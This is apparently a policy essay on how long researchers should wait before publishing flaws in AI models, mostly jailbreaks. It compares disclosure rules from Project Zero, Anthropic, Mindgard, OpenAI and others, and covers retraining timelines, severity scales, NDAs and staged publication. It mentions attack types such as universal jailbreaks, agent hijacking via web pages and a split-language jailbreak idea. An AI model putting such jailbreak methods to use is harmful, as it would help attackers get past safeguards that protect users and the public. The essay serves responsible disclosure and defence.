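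Anthropic's dates are also less fixed, since the company can extend them. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, published earlier in 2026 by the security company VulnCheck, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being disclosed and another 168 that were about to reach it. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some critical and high-severity bugs were past the deadline and still unpublished, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may well have been kind to the maintainers, but a vendor that saw this could reasonably expect the next deadline to move too.

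Both policies concern bugs that these companies find and report to others. Project Zero reports bugs in software and occasionally hardware. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers software that the company examines, and leaves reports from outside researchers to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. That policy generally excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models and problems with the content of prompts and responses. Anthropic's policy on HackerOne, a platform for bug reports, asks people to email jailbreaks to a dedicated address. But neither of the November policies entitles someone who reports a jailbreak in Claude to publish it after 30 days, so these deadlines can be applied to model flaws only by analogy.

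Google's researchers will soon give other vendors 30 days from the report, but Google has not put a similar limit on its automatic publication of reports about its own products. Google's *Expanding Transparency* describes a plan to publish automatically any such report that earns $10,000 or more and is submitted on or after 1 December 2026. Publication will come at least 30 days after Google fixes the bug, so the date depends on the repair. Researchers may publish sooner, and Google asks only for reasonable notice.

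### Which reasons apply to model flaws

Deciding whether a bug is fixed is even harder when the bug is in an AI model. Silvanovich finds the question especially hard when the code is not public and the vendor doesn't ship it to users, which is also true of most commercial models. She expects it to get harder as vendors try measures other than patches, such as temporarily disabling part of a program. For an AI model, one such measure is a classifier that blocks a jailbreak while the weights stay the same.

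In the opening example, the old 90+30 rule gave two possible publication dates, depending on whether the classifier counted as a repair. Under Full X, nobody has to decide. With the retrained model due around day 150, the dates are:

| Deadline, applied by analogy | Publication | Time from publication to the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Day 90 | 60 days |
| 60 days | Day 60 | 90 days |
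| 30 days | Day 30 | 120 days |

The last column shows the drawback of that simplicity. For two to four months, anyone could read about a weakness still in the model, and the classifier would be the main protection.

Rediscovery is a reason for haste with models too. Anyone with access to a chatbot can search for jailbreaks, and skilled testers have found a universal one within hours. Hackaday reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, considers any bug reported with the help of AI public by definition. Someone could take the same view of jailbreaks found by automated tools. Google describes a fifteenfold rise in duplicate bug reports since 2023, but figures on software bugs like this one don't show how often two people find the same jailbreak.

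Silvanovich's point about patches mostly doesn't apply to a model that runs on the vendor's servers. When the vendor updates a classifier there, attackers get no new code to compare with the old. They can notice that a prompt has stopped working only if they already had it. Keeping a jailbreak secret after the update therefore still denies attackers a starting point for variants that the classifier might miss. A vendor could argue for extra time to look for those variants.

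The expectation that vendors can work faster holds for classifier updates and perhaps for fine-tuning, but not for a new training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of making its next frontier model, from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted better safety and security measures in place first, and said that no incident had prompted the delay. A researcher's deadline would very probably not have made the company start sooner, and it would be worrying if the company had started before those measures were ready.

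The delay can equally be used to argue for fixed dates. If a finder had agreed in the autumn to wait for Anthropic's next model, her embargo would have lasted at least six weeks longer for reasons unrelated to the flaw she found.

How much users gain from early publication depends on the flaw. If a malicious web page can take control of an AI agent that reads email, people who learn of this can disconnect the agent from their accounts. But if a jailbreak gets a model to help with a biological weapon, the people in danger may never have used the model, and knowing about the jailbreak doesn't help them protect themselves. Publication might still help other vendors and put pressure on this one, but informing users is a much weaker reason to publish.

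Project Zero's claim that publishing unfixed bugs does little harm is the hardest to apply to AI models. The team argued that few bugs are still unfixed at the deadline and that a patch usually follows soon after, so the period of exposure is short. A vendor that must retrain a model to repair a flaw will miss a 30-day deadline nearly every time, often by months. As Project Zero shortens its own deadline to 30 days, more software bugs may also be unfixed on publication day, and we can't tell from the record under the 90-day rule how much harm that would do.

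### Overloaded maintainers

The loudest objection to the new deadlines is that people who maintain software already have more reports than they can handle. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted by ITPro, thinks maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". According to VulnCheck, 100,000 vulnerabilities had been discovered in 2026 by November, more than twice the total for all of 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 1,407 vulnerabilities in its October update alone, according to Help Net Security's *November 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, says the open-source projects he works on face "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. Maintainers of those projects also use language models to write repairs.

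Silvanovich replied that volunteer projects had fixed every bug Project Zero reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. This is good evidence that volunteers can meet the deadline for a careful report from a well-known team, but weaker evidence of how they cope with everything else. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. That figure probably makes the maintainers look slower than they are, because some of the reports were only days old and Anthropic had sent more than half without an independent check, so some may be mistaken. Even so, thousands of reports were waiting. Anthropic tries to help maintainers by suggesting a patch where it can and agreeing on a pace before it sends a project many reports.

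The objection is weaker for the largest AI developers, which have paid staff they can reassign. Mathur reports that Anthropic was transferring more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that it had already found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A small group that publishes an open-weight model for free is closer to the volunteers Hutchins has in mind.

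### Fixing the wrong thing first

Vendors told Project Zero that a harsh deadline would lead them to fix the bugs it reports ahead of more severe ones. Before the new policy, Project Zero had already acknowledged that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that had no deadline. It argued that more researchers should set deadlines, because vendors would then have to rank bugs by impact and hire enough people to fix them all. That might work for vendors that can hire, but a vendor with a fixed number of engineers would just miss more deadlines if every report had one.

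Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys defended the deadline more bluntly in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, calling the vendors' concern fair but saying "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". This is a good reason to hurry with a bug that attackers are likely to find. It doesn't answer the vendors' concern, because attackers may be just as likely to find the more severe bug that engineers have put aside to meet the deadline.

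A short deadline could also distort how a vendor chooses to repair a single flaw in an AI model. A vendor with 30 days will favour whatever it can finish in 30 days, which usually means teaching a classifier to recognise the reported prompt. Training the model to resist the whole family of prompts takes longer and may do more good, but the vendor gets no credit for it by the deadline. A finder could partly correct for this by testing variants of her prompt shortly before she publishes and reporting how many still work. The deadline would stay the same, and a vendor that had done the more thorough repair would look better when she published.

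Vendors also warned that some of them might stop trying if they had no hope of meeting the deadline. Project Zero responded by shortening the period in stages, on the theory that vendors would improve their processes along the way. That theory is reasonable for software teams, but it is little help to a vendor whose repair depends on a training run that takes months however well its staff are organised.

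### Flaws that nobody can yet repair

A strict deadline sometimes means publishing a flaw for which no repair exists. Project Zero has accepted this for software. Before the new policy, if a vendor said it could not or would not fix a bug, Project Zero published the details and marked the report "WontFix". The team reasoned that a problem the vendor declines to patch is no longer a security matter, so there is nothing to keep secret. That gives vendors a reason to assess reports carefully, but it would be a poor way to treat a jailbreak, because a vendor may be unable to remove one from a model and still have good reason to consider it dangerous.

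Silvanovich writes that Project Zero has occasionally made exceptions to its deadline, including for the hardware flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and will continue to do so. Anthropic similarly promises to agree on a timeline with the vendor when software is hard to deploy or the repair requires changing a technical standard. So even advocates of fixed deadlines accept that some repairs take too long to meet them. A vendor that needs five months to retrain a model could fairly ask for the same treatment.

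Project Zero responds that hardware makers should plan for the sudden publication of a serious flaw, including how to protect users without a patch, because defenders may not be the first to find it. AI vendors can often follow this advice more easily than chip makers, since a classifier update protects every user of a hosted model at once. For a jailbreak like the one in the opening example, a fixed deadline of 60 or 90 days leaves time to build the update and test it against variants. Thirty days might be enough for a first version, but perhaps not for a careful rewrite.

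A fixed deadline is harder to defend when a classifier can't recognise the flaw, as with an agent that oversteps its instructions using ordinary commands. Publication would then leave users with only cruder protections, such as switching the agent off. The finder could still use the deadline to announce that the flaw exists, which products have it and what users can do, while holding back the working prompt and setting no date for the details. Project Zero's policy doesn't allow for this, because the team publishes full technical details at the deadline. But the team has also argued that announcing a bug's existence gives attackers little they can use, which supports issuing at least the warning on a fixed date.

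## The case for deadlines that can be extended or tiered

A finder could base the deadline on how long the repair should take. A vendor that only has to rewrite a system prompt would get a few weeks, and a vendor that has to retrain its model would get months, provided it protects users in the meantime. Without that protection, the extra months would give anyone who rediscovers the flaw more time to exploit it.

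Many disclosure policies make some allowance for slow software repairs. Rules that mention retraining are much rarer.

### Mindgard's retraining clause

Mindgard is an AI security company that looks for and reports flaws in other companies' products. As of April 2026, its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has a section on AI, so the policy covers model flaws directly.

Mindgard may accept a repair that leaves the model's weights unchanged, such as filters on requests and answers, a hardened system prompt, or a change in how the product looks up documents. The company judges a repair by how robust it is, whatever the method. It may refuse to close the case if someone can get past the mitigation just by rewording the prompt.

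Mindgard acknowledges that some flaws can be fixed only by fine-tuning or retraining, which can take a lot of time and computing power. It promises to consider this when a vendor asks for an extension, as long as the vendor uses interim defences, such as filters, while it retrains. An extension generally lasts up to 30 days, and Mindgard may renew it if the vendor shows further progress.

Under this policy, a vendor gets a fair hearing but isn't entitled to more time, because Mindgard decides case by case and can change any timeline at its sole discretion. A vendor in the middle of a training run would also probably struggle to show progress, since a half-trained model matches neither of Mindgard's two examples, which are a patch that is ready to test and a coordinated plan for releasing it.

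The rewording test fits awkwardly with the retraining clause. If a filter passes the test, Mindgard may count it as a complete repair, and the vendor has no reason to ask for more time. If the filter fails, the case stays open, but the filter is not protecting users very well, and an extension requires that protection. The clause seems to suit filters that survive rewording but that specialists can still bypass. Mindgard would have to decide that such a filter protects users well enough to justify an extension but is not a complete repair.

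Mindgard's policy is also unclear about which period would be extended. It first sets a 90-day deadline that runs from the first attempts at private disclosure. It later commits Mindgard to publishing 30 days after its initial report, and a later clause on flaws under active exploitation also refers to "Day 30". The 30-day commitment isn't limited to vendors that never reply, though that may be the intent, since Mindgard treats a vendor as non-responsive after at least three attempts over 30 days or more. A vendor that receives a report should therefore ask which period applies.

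Mindgard's *Disclosures*, a running tally on its website, counts 156 flaws reported to 24 vendors. The vendors accepted 132 and patched 98, about three-quarters of those accepted. The totals don't separate flaws in models from bugs in the software around them (one entry concerns an Nvidia library for running language models), so they don't show whether any vendor has received extra time for retraining.

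### What other finders do about a late repair

HiddenLayer, another AI security company, wants the public warned earlier when a repair is slow. Its *Responsible disclosure policy* allows 60 days before disclosure, and sometimes 30 more, for instance when a vendor in regular contact is about to release a patch. If a fix is unlikely to arrive in the agreed time, the maintainer must post a public advisory that lists possible mitigations. HiddenLayer may then share details of the flaw to help others protect themselves. If the maintainer refuses to post an advisory, the 60-day limit presumably still applies.

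The 60 days start when HiddenLayer's staff discover the flaw or receive a written report of it, so a vendor told a week later has only 53 days. But HiddenLayer asks people who find flaws in its own systems to give it at least 90 days' notice. The policy doesn't mention retraining, and its references to patches and maintainers come from software, so it applies to flaws in a model's weights only by analogy.

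Anthropic's policy for bugs that its models find in other people's software has more ways to extend the deadline. A vendor that is making progress as the deadline approaches can ask for 14 more days. For findings that need "exceptional remediation complexity", Anthropic reserves the right to adjust the deadline and promises to explain why. The policy sets no upper limit on this adjustment, and retraining would be an obvious candidate for it if the policy covered models. When a pattern affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before the finding becomes public, which would suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

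Other security firms, whose rules also concern software, set different conditions for vendors that need more time. Rapid7 publishes after 60 days but may grant 30 more if the vendor makes a consistent good-faith effort. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 120 days. If a vendor then can't reasonably explain why there is no fix, the Zero Day Initiative publishes a limited advisory with a mitigation. The consultancy MDSec is the most patient of the three. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats 90 days as only a guideline, and the firm won't publish before a fix is available if the vendor sends regular updates and the two can agree on a timeline.

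### A jailbreak that takes 150 days to train out

In a slightly slower version of the opening case, the researcher reports a universal jailbreak on day 0, the vendor's classifier starts blocking it on day 14, and the retrained model reaches users on day 150. The table applies when the vendor cooperates, nobody is exploiting the flaw, and only the retrained model counts as the repair.

| Rule | How it covers a model flaw | Publication without an extension | What an extension could do |
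|---|---|---|---|
| Mindgard, 90-day deadline | Directly | Day 90 | Two of 30 days reach day 150 |
| Mindgard, 30-day clause | Directly | Day 30 | Four of 30 days reach day 150 |
| HiddenLayer | By analogy | Day 60 or slightly sooner | Up to 30 days more |
| Anthropic, critical or high severity | By analogy | Day 30 | Day 44; later if exceptionally complex |
| Anthropic, other severities | By analogy | Day 45 | Day 59; later if exceptionally complex |
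| Rapid7 | By analogy | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Zero Day Initiative | By analogy | Day 120, as a limited advisory | Depends on the vendor's explanation |
| MDSec | By analogy | Day 90, as a guideline | Day 150, with regular updates and an agreed timeline |
| Project Zero since November 2026 | By analogy | Day 90 | No extension for the vendor |

Mindgard's two extensions last exactly until day 150, so the vendor has to ask for a third if the training slips by a week.

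The dates change if the classifier counts as the repair. Anthropic's policy, applied by analogy, would allow some details to be published on day 14, when the "patch" appears, and the full technical details 30 days later, on day 44. MDSec would also have a fix to publish on day 14. A vendor that wants a longer embargo therefore has a reason to tell the researcher that its classifier is not a real repair, even while it assures customers that the problem is under control. The researcher could reasonably ask the vendor to put what it told her in writing.

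### Tiers by severity

Deadlines can also vary by how dangerous the flaw is, as Anthropic's do for software. Someone then has to decide each flaw's tier. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer, though it may not if it has credible evidence that attackers are using the bug. A maintainer who rates a high-severity bug as medium would therefore usually gain 15 days.

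AI developers have an even stronger motive to give low ratings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that developers like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testers, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Developers also grade reports themselves, often using unpublished criteria, and a flaw that one company puts in its top category might seem minor to another. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want each company to publish criteria detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply. Where a company grades its own reports, they would ideally let the finder appeal to an independent expert. The company's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would include these decisions in its published statistics.

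Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on shared criteria for rating the severity of jailbreaks, at least for cyberattacks. The criteria are modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software bugs. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates the proposal to 30 June 2026, when Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5. Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale soon afterwards.

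An assessor using Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It gets the top score of 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and the model's output either matches a specialist's or speeds specialists up significantly. Breadth is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works for, and one that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

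The total score determines a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor may raise the provisional level but not lower it.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it that month, when no other tool could, would have rated much higher than the same jailbreak does today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero. So a rating can fall during a long embargo as other models gain the same capability.

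The same reasoning favours Anthropic in its dispute with the US government over Fable 5. If weaker models really could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, that bypass would score little or nothing for capability gain. It is sensible to ask what an attacker gains, but the benefit to Anthropic is a good reason to have outsiders test the scale before anyone attaches consequences to it.

Anthropic's draft sets no disclosure periods, and anyone who added them would run into a problem with the scale's discoverability axis. A technique scores 0 on that axis if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and gets the full score if it is public, so the embargo itself lowers the rating. A finder using the scale to decide how long to wait should therefore score the jailbreak as if the prompt were already public, because she is trying to judge how dangerous publication would be.

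### Tiers by type of repair

The most direct way to match the deadline to the repair is to give each type of repair its own period. As an illustration based on the few repair times vendors have disclosed, a finder might allow 30 days for a change to the application or system prompt, 45 for a classifier, 90 for fine-tuning and 150 for a new training run. However, a vendor may use several of these repairs on the same flaw, and the finder usually has to trust the vendor about which one is necessary.

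It isn't clear which responses to a model flaw count as repairs. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) considers how the methods that security teams use for software would work for machine learning. It follows the usual distinction between a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the whole system, and a mitigation, which leaves the code in place but makes the flaw less harmful. The paper gives filtering inputs as an example of a mitigation, so a classifier that filters inputs would be one too. Retraining is harder to place, because a model has no faulty lines of code to delete. Strictly, only withdrawing the model would certainly count as a fix.

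Mindgard avoids this problem by judging the result. A finder who wants tiers could similarly define them by what the vendor has to achieve. The short period would end when the reported prompt and simple rewordings fail, and the long one when the model resists the same family of prompts with its classifier switched off. The finder would need the vendor's help to test the model without its classifier, since outsiders can't normally switch it off.

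Some flaws belong to a whole method of building models. Spring and colleagues distinguish between flaws in a product's configuration, in the product itself, in a protocol that many products share, and in an underlying algorithm. CERT/CC has published a notice about a flaw of the last kind, in gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce errors. If a model is trained this way to classify inputs, attackers can make it misclassify almost any input. Spring and colleagues note that nobody knew how to prevent such attacks in principle. A deadline based on the repair would never have expired, but CERT/CC published the notice without one, and people who relied on these models were better off for knowing about the flaw.

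If the finder and the vendor can't agree on what repair a flaw needs, an outsider could decide. Cattell and colleagues propose an independent panel to settle disputes about reported flaws. The panel would mainly rule on whether something is a flaw, but it could also rule on whether the vendor has to retrain the model.

### When a flaw is urgent and slow to repair

Setting deadlines by severity can conflict with setting them by repair time. Anthropic lists the lack of a near-term mitigation as one reason to raise a jailbreak's CJS level, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to patch. Mindgard treats a slow repair as a reason to consider allowing more time. Anthropic's deadlines for software are shorter for more severe bugs. If a finder applied similar deadlines to the CJS scale, a vendor could get less time because its repair required long retraining.

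When a vendor has no way to protect users from a flaw, they are in more danger and need to know sooner, but attackers can also do more with the details. It is therefore reasonable either to disclose the flaw earlier or to withhold the details longer.

The conflict hardly arises in the 150-day example. The classifier is a near-term mitigation, so the assessor has no reason to raise the level for lack of one, and the vendor meets Mindgard's condition for an extension. The conflict does arise when no classifier can recognise the jailbreak, because the vendor has no interim defence to offer in return for more time, and publishing the prompt would expose everyone who uses the model.

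Much of this conflict comes from using a single deadline for every step. Users urgently need a warning and crude protections, such as limits on who can use the model or which tools it can operate, but most people don't urgently need the prompt that triggers the flaw. Severity could therefore determine how soon the vendor must act and warn its users, while the type of repair determines how long the prompt stays private. Project Zero, which doesn't use severity to set its deadline, would answer that attackers may find the flaw regardless of what anyone publishes. That is a good reason to limit how long the prompt stays private, but that limit can still be later than the vendor's deadline to act and warn users.

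### Separate dates for the flaw's existence, nature and details

In staged publication, the finder first announces that a flaw exists, then describes its general nature, and finally releases the full details. Project Zero does the first stage for software by publishing early notices about new bugs. According to Willis, Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Project Zero, joined the trial of these notices.

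The notices give attackers some information. Some of Project Zero's entries for Apple name its "Image Frameworks", so an attacker knows roughly where to look. A notice that somebody has found a universal jailbreak in a particular chatbot would reveal less, because skilled testers find one in nearly every model they try. For the same reason, users would learn little from the notice unless it also described what the jailbreak could make the model do. Schneier on Security expressed mixed feelings about Project Zero's notices even for software.

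The middle stage is the difficult one for jailbreaks. The general idea of a jailbreak may be most of what an attacker needs, whereas exploiting a memory bug still takes skilled work after its general nature is known. If a researcher revealed that a model answers any request split between two languages, readers could try it the same afternoon. A general description should therefore cover the effect, such as which kinds of request get through and in which products, and leave the method for the last stage.

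Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar division. Non-disclosure agreements in bug bounty programmes would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their work at a high level once the vendor has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed. Such an agreement would give researchers a date for the high-level description but none for publishing the full prompts and outputs.

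*Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of flaws in language-model systems, divides its material by audience. Everyone can read the experimental method, sanitised prompts, scoring rules and summary figures. Only the affected providers, and peer reviewers who agree to confidentiality, get the full transcripts and the key that links each result to a provider's model. The providers can use these to repair the flaws and later check that the repairs still work.

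*Unvalidated Trust* describes roughly how the flaws work without saying whose models have them. Project Zero uses the reverse order, first publishing a notice that names the vendor but doesn't explain the mechanism. Customers need the name to decide whether to switch a product off, while other developers get more from the mechanism because they can test their own models for the same flaw.

In the 150-day example, the researcher could announce in the first week that the jailbreak exists. Once the classifier has held up against her variants, perhaps by day 30, she could explain which kinds of request got through and what companies using the model should do. She could withhold the prompt itself until the retrained model is released or a backstop date arrives, whichever comes first. Anyone else who found the jailbreak could still use it if they got past the classifier, but users would know about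 it from the first week instead of learning of it five months later.

### If every flaw becomes a retraining problem

A vendor that gets more time for retraining has a reason to say that every flaw needs retraining, and Google already describes jailbreak repairs in general as long-term work. A vendor could say this honestly about almost any jailbreak, since more training could make a model at least somewhat more resistant to it. The extended deadline would then become the normal one.

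So the finder needs conditions that a vendor can meet only by working on the repair. The first is evidence of progress. Rapid7's good-faith effort is hard for an outsider to observe. The condition for Project Zero's old grace period, a commitment to ship a fix within 14 days, was easier to check. A vendor can't promise a retrained model in two weeks, but it can commit to earlier steps. It might agree to have a test for the flaw by day 45 and to give the researcher a fine-tuned candidate to try by day 90.

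A missed date should have consequences. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, allows OpenAI to publish if timelines shift or if it and the vendor disagree materially about severity or patching. Similarly, the researcher could end the extension if the candidate model is late.

She also has to test the interim protection, preferably with variants of her prompt that she has never shown the vendor. If none of them gets through, a standard rule of thumb gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, on how often such variants succeed:

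highest plausible success rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of failed attempts

Sixty failed attempts put the attack's success rate below about 5%. To show that the classifier blocks 99% of variants, she would need about 300 failures in a row. Both figures assume that her attempts are independent and resemble those attackers will make. The second assumption is optimistic, because attackers adapt to whatever the classifier blocks. Since nobody knows how long a classifier update holds in daily use, she should repeat the test before each renewal.

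HiddenLayer's rule could be adapted to discourage vendors from exaggerating how long a repair will take. Under the rule, if a vendor can't repair the flaw in time, its first step must be to post a public advisory. The researcher could require a similar advisory in exchange for an extension. A vendor that really needs to retrain would lose some goodwill by telling its customers that the flaw will remain in the model for months. A vendor that could finish sooner would probably prefer to do so. The advisory would also serve as the first stage of publication, so users would gain something from the delay too.

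Finally, the extensions need a cap. Mindgard sets no limit on renewals, and MDSec will wait as long as the vendor keeps reporting progress towards an agreed date, so both could in principle wait for years. A cap of 90 days, the most that Rapid7's standard extension allows, would rule out retraining in the example and amount to a fixed deadline. A cap of 150 days would leave no room for delays in the training. A cap of 180 days, or 90 plus three extensions, would give the vendor a month to spare. There is too little evidence on how long retraining takes to show that 180 days is the right cap, but the researcher should name a cap when she reports the flaw. If she first mentions one in the fifth month, the vendor will reasonably treat it as another date to negotiate.

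## Letting the vendor, the next model release or a coordinator set the date

A cap on extensions helps only if the researcher is free to publish when the extensions run out. AI vendors' terms for reports about their own systems often let the vendor decide whether and when she may publish.

### Vendor consent

In the rules for its public bug bounty, as of May 2026, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal a vulnerability, or even that it exists, until they have its written confirmation. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing to avoid harming its services, its customers or anyone else. It promises to acknowledge each report within three business days but sets no time limit for the confirmation.

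The bounty runs on HackerOne, whose rules also apply. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, last updated in July 2026, a report normally becomes public within 30 days of a request if the vendor has resolved the flaw and neither side objects. Some programmes require the vendor's approval instead. If the vendor leaves a request unanswered for 180 days, a researcher who has followed up at least every 30 days may publish anyway. This resembles a backstop date, but the vendor can avoid it by refusing the request. It also doesn't apply if a programme's policy prohibits publication, and Anthropic's requirement of written confirmation probably counts as such a policy.

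In November 2025, OpenAI told researchers on Bugcrowd, a platform similar to HackerOne, to keep details confidential until its security team authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days of receiving the report. The 90 days are a target for OpenAI's staff, so a researcher who has heard nothing by day 90 still has no permission to publish. The target dates from OpenAI's 2023 disclosure policy, but by June 2026 OpenAI had removed it from its own disclosure page, which refers researchers to the bounty page for the rules.

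These terms also make it risky for a finder to set her own deadline. Both companies offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, and both deny it to people who make threats. OpenAI's 2023 policy excluded disclosure made "under threat of full disclosure", which comes close to describing a deadline. The later wording on Bugcrowd refers more loosely to threats and duress. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks reporters to include any plans to publish, so naming a date should be acceptable, but it also requires reports to be unconditional. A researcher would be wise to present her date as one she gives every vendor and to ask for nothing in return.

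Both companies wrote these rules for software and online services, and both exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI explains that safety issues in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. Its confidentiality rule may still apply to jailbreaks, because OpenAI extends safe harbour to research on model issues if researchers follow the policy, which includes waiting for authorisation. A researcher who wants the legal protection may therefore have to wait for permission to publish a jailbreak that the programme doesn't accept.

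In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second public bounty, this one for safety flaws. It accepts attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may reward other flaws if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Whether a flaw qualifies for the public bounty therefore depends partly on the kind of repair it needs. Flaws that may require retraining mostly go to a feedback form or a private programme.

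### Confidentiality agreements

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Participants also get free access to the latest model behind its live classifiers. In return, they sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may tell people that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need Anthropic's express consent to reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", or to describe the classifiers.

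The non-disclosure agreement (NDA) for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and kept the NDA requirement. OpenAI does not give an end date for the confidentiality.

There is a serious reason for this secrecy. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to narrow the agreements, but they accept that someone could use a published jailbreak to cause serious harm before the company has blocked it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and explosives. The vendor may also know things the finder doesn't, such as whether its logs show other people trying the same technique. Joining a bounty programme is also voluntary.

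But the danger is much greater before the repair than after it. Even if the prompt itself has to stay private after the repair, it isn't clear why a participant can't say, a year later, that she found a universal jailbreak in a particular model and that the company took six weeks to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public, and they are probably right about this kind of information.

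It also matters less that the programmes are voluntary if researchers have nowhere else to report flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that researchers outside the programmes have no safe way to report a jailbreak concerning biological or chemical weapons. This is a slight overstatement, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to an open form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. The page sets no conditions on publication, but it doesn't guarantee a reply or legal protection for using the form.

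Anthropic has more open terms for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. After Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026, Anthropic invited researchers to submit such jailbreaks through a separate HackerOne programme. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can take part without signing an NDA, report the same jailbreak to other affected vendors, and publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open terms to pressure from the US government, which had forced the model offline, rather than to any difference in how dangerous the jailbreaks are. The terms they describe don't cover disagreements over the date.

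Google has no comparable programme. Google (2023) offered rewards for AI flaws, but not for harmful answers that people could find online. A year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* described plans to pay selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to develop objective ways of assessing them. But the dedicated AI reward programme that Google launched in October 2025 again excluded jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google's view that such a programme isn't the right approach to them, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google asking people to report jailbreaks through the feedback buttons in its products instead.

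Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those buttons. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't explain the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. Google and the reporter then have no agreed embargo, so the reporter has to choose a disclosure date without knowing whether anyone has read the report.

| Route | Accepts jailbreaks? | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public bug bounty | No | After written confirmation, with no time limit for giving it |
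| OpenAI, security bug bounty | No | After authorisation, which OpenAI aimed to give within 90 days |
| Anthropic, model-safety bounty | Universal ones on biological threats | Only with express consent, even after the repair |
| OpenAI, biological bounty | Universal ones on biological threats | NDA, with no stated end |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Ones that help with cyberattacks | Once the finder has coordinated the timing with Anthropic |
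| Anthropic, open form | Universal ones on biological threats | No stated terms |
| Google, in-product feedback | Yes | No stated terms |

Only the OpenAI security bounty gives a number of days, and it doesn't accept jailbreaks. So applying the 90-day aim to a jailbreak is mostly reasoning by analogy.

A vendor that controls the date has little reason to agree to an early one, and may prefer not to answer at all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. When Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025, he got only an automated response. A finder who has promised to wait for the vendor's consent has few options if the vendor doesn't reply.

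Strict terms could also drive away the people they are meant to restrain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say many jailbreakers publish on X instead of signing an NDA, and note that Anthropic itself has warned that people may sell jailbreaks if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. Their evidence that NDAs are causing this is thin, consisting mainly of comments on the forum Hacker News, where one reader with relevant interests found the agreement "a lot to ask".

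### Waiting for the next model

The vendor and the finder could instead agree to keep a flaw secret until the next model comes out. This option suits flaws that only retraining can repair, because users would get the repair on the day the details became public. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, so the finder wouldn't have to trust the vendor's account of its progress. The vendor also has strong commercial reasons to release the model, and delaying it to keep a jailbreak secret would be expensive.

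The two sides would first have to agree on which release they mean. A point release such as Fable 5.1 may not include the retraining that the finder is waiting for. A release can also come too soon to include the repair. If a company launches a model three weeks after the report, it probably finished most of the training before it heard of the flaw.

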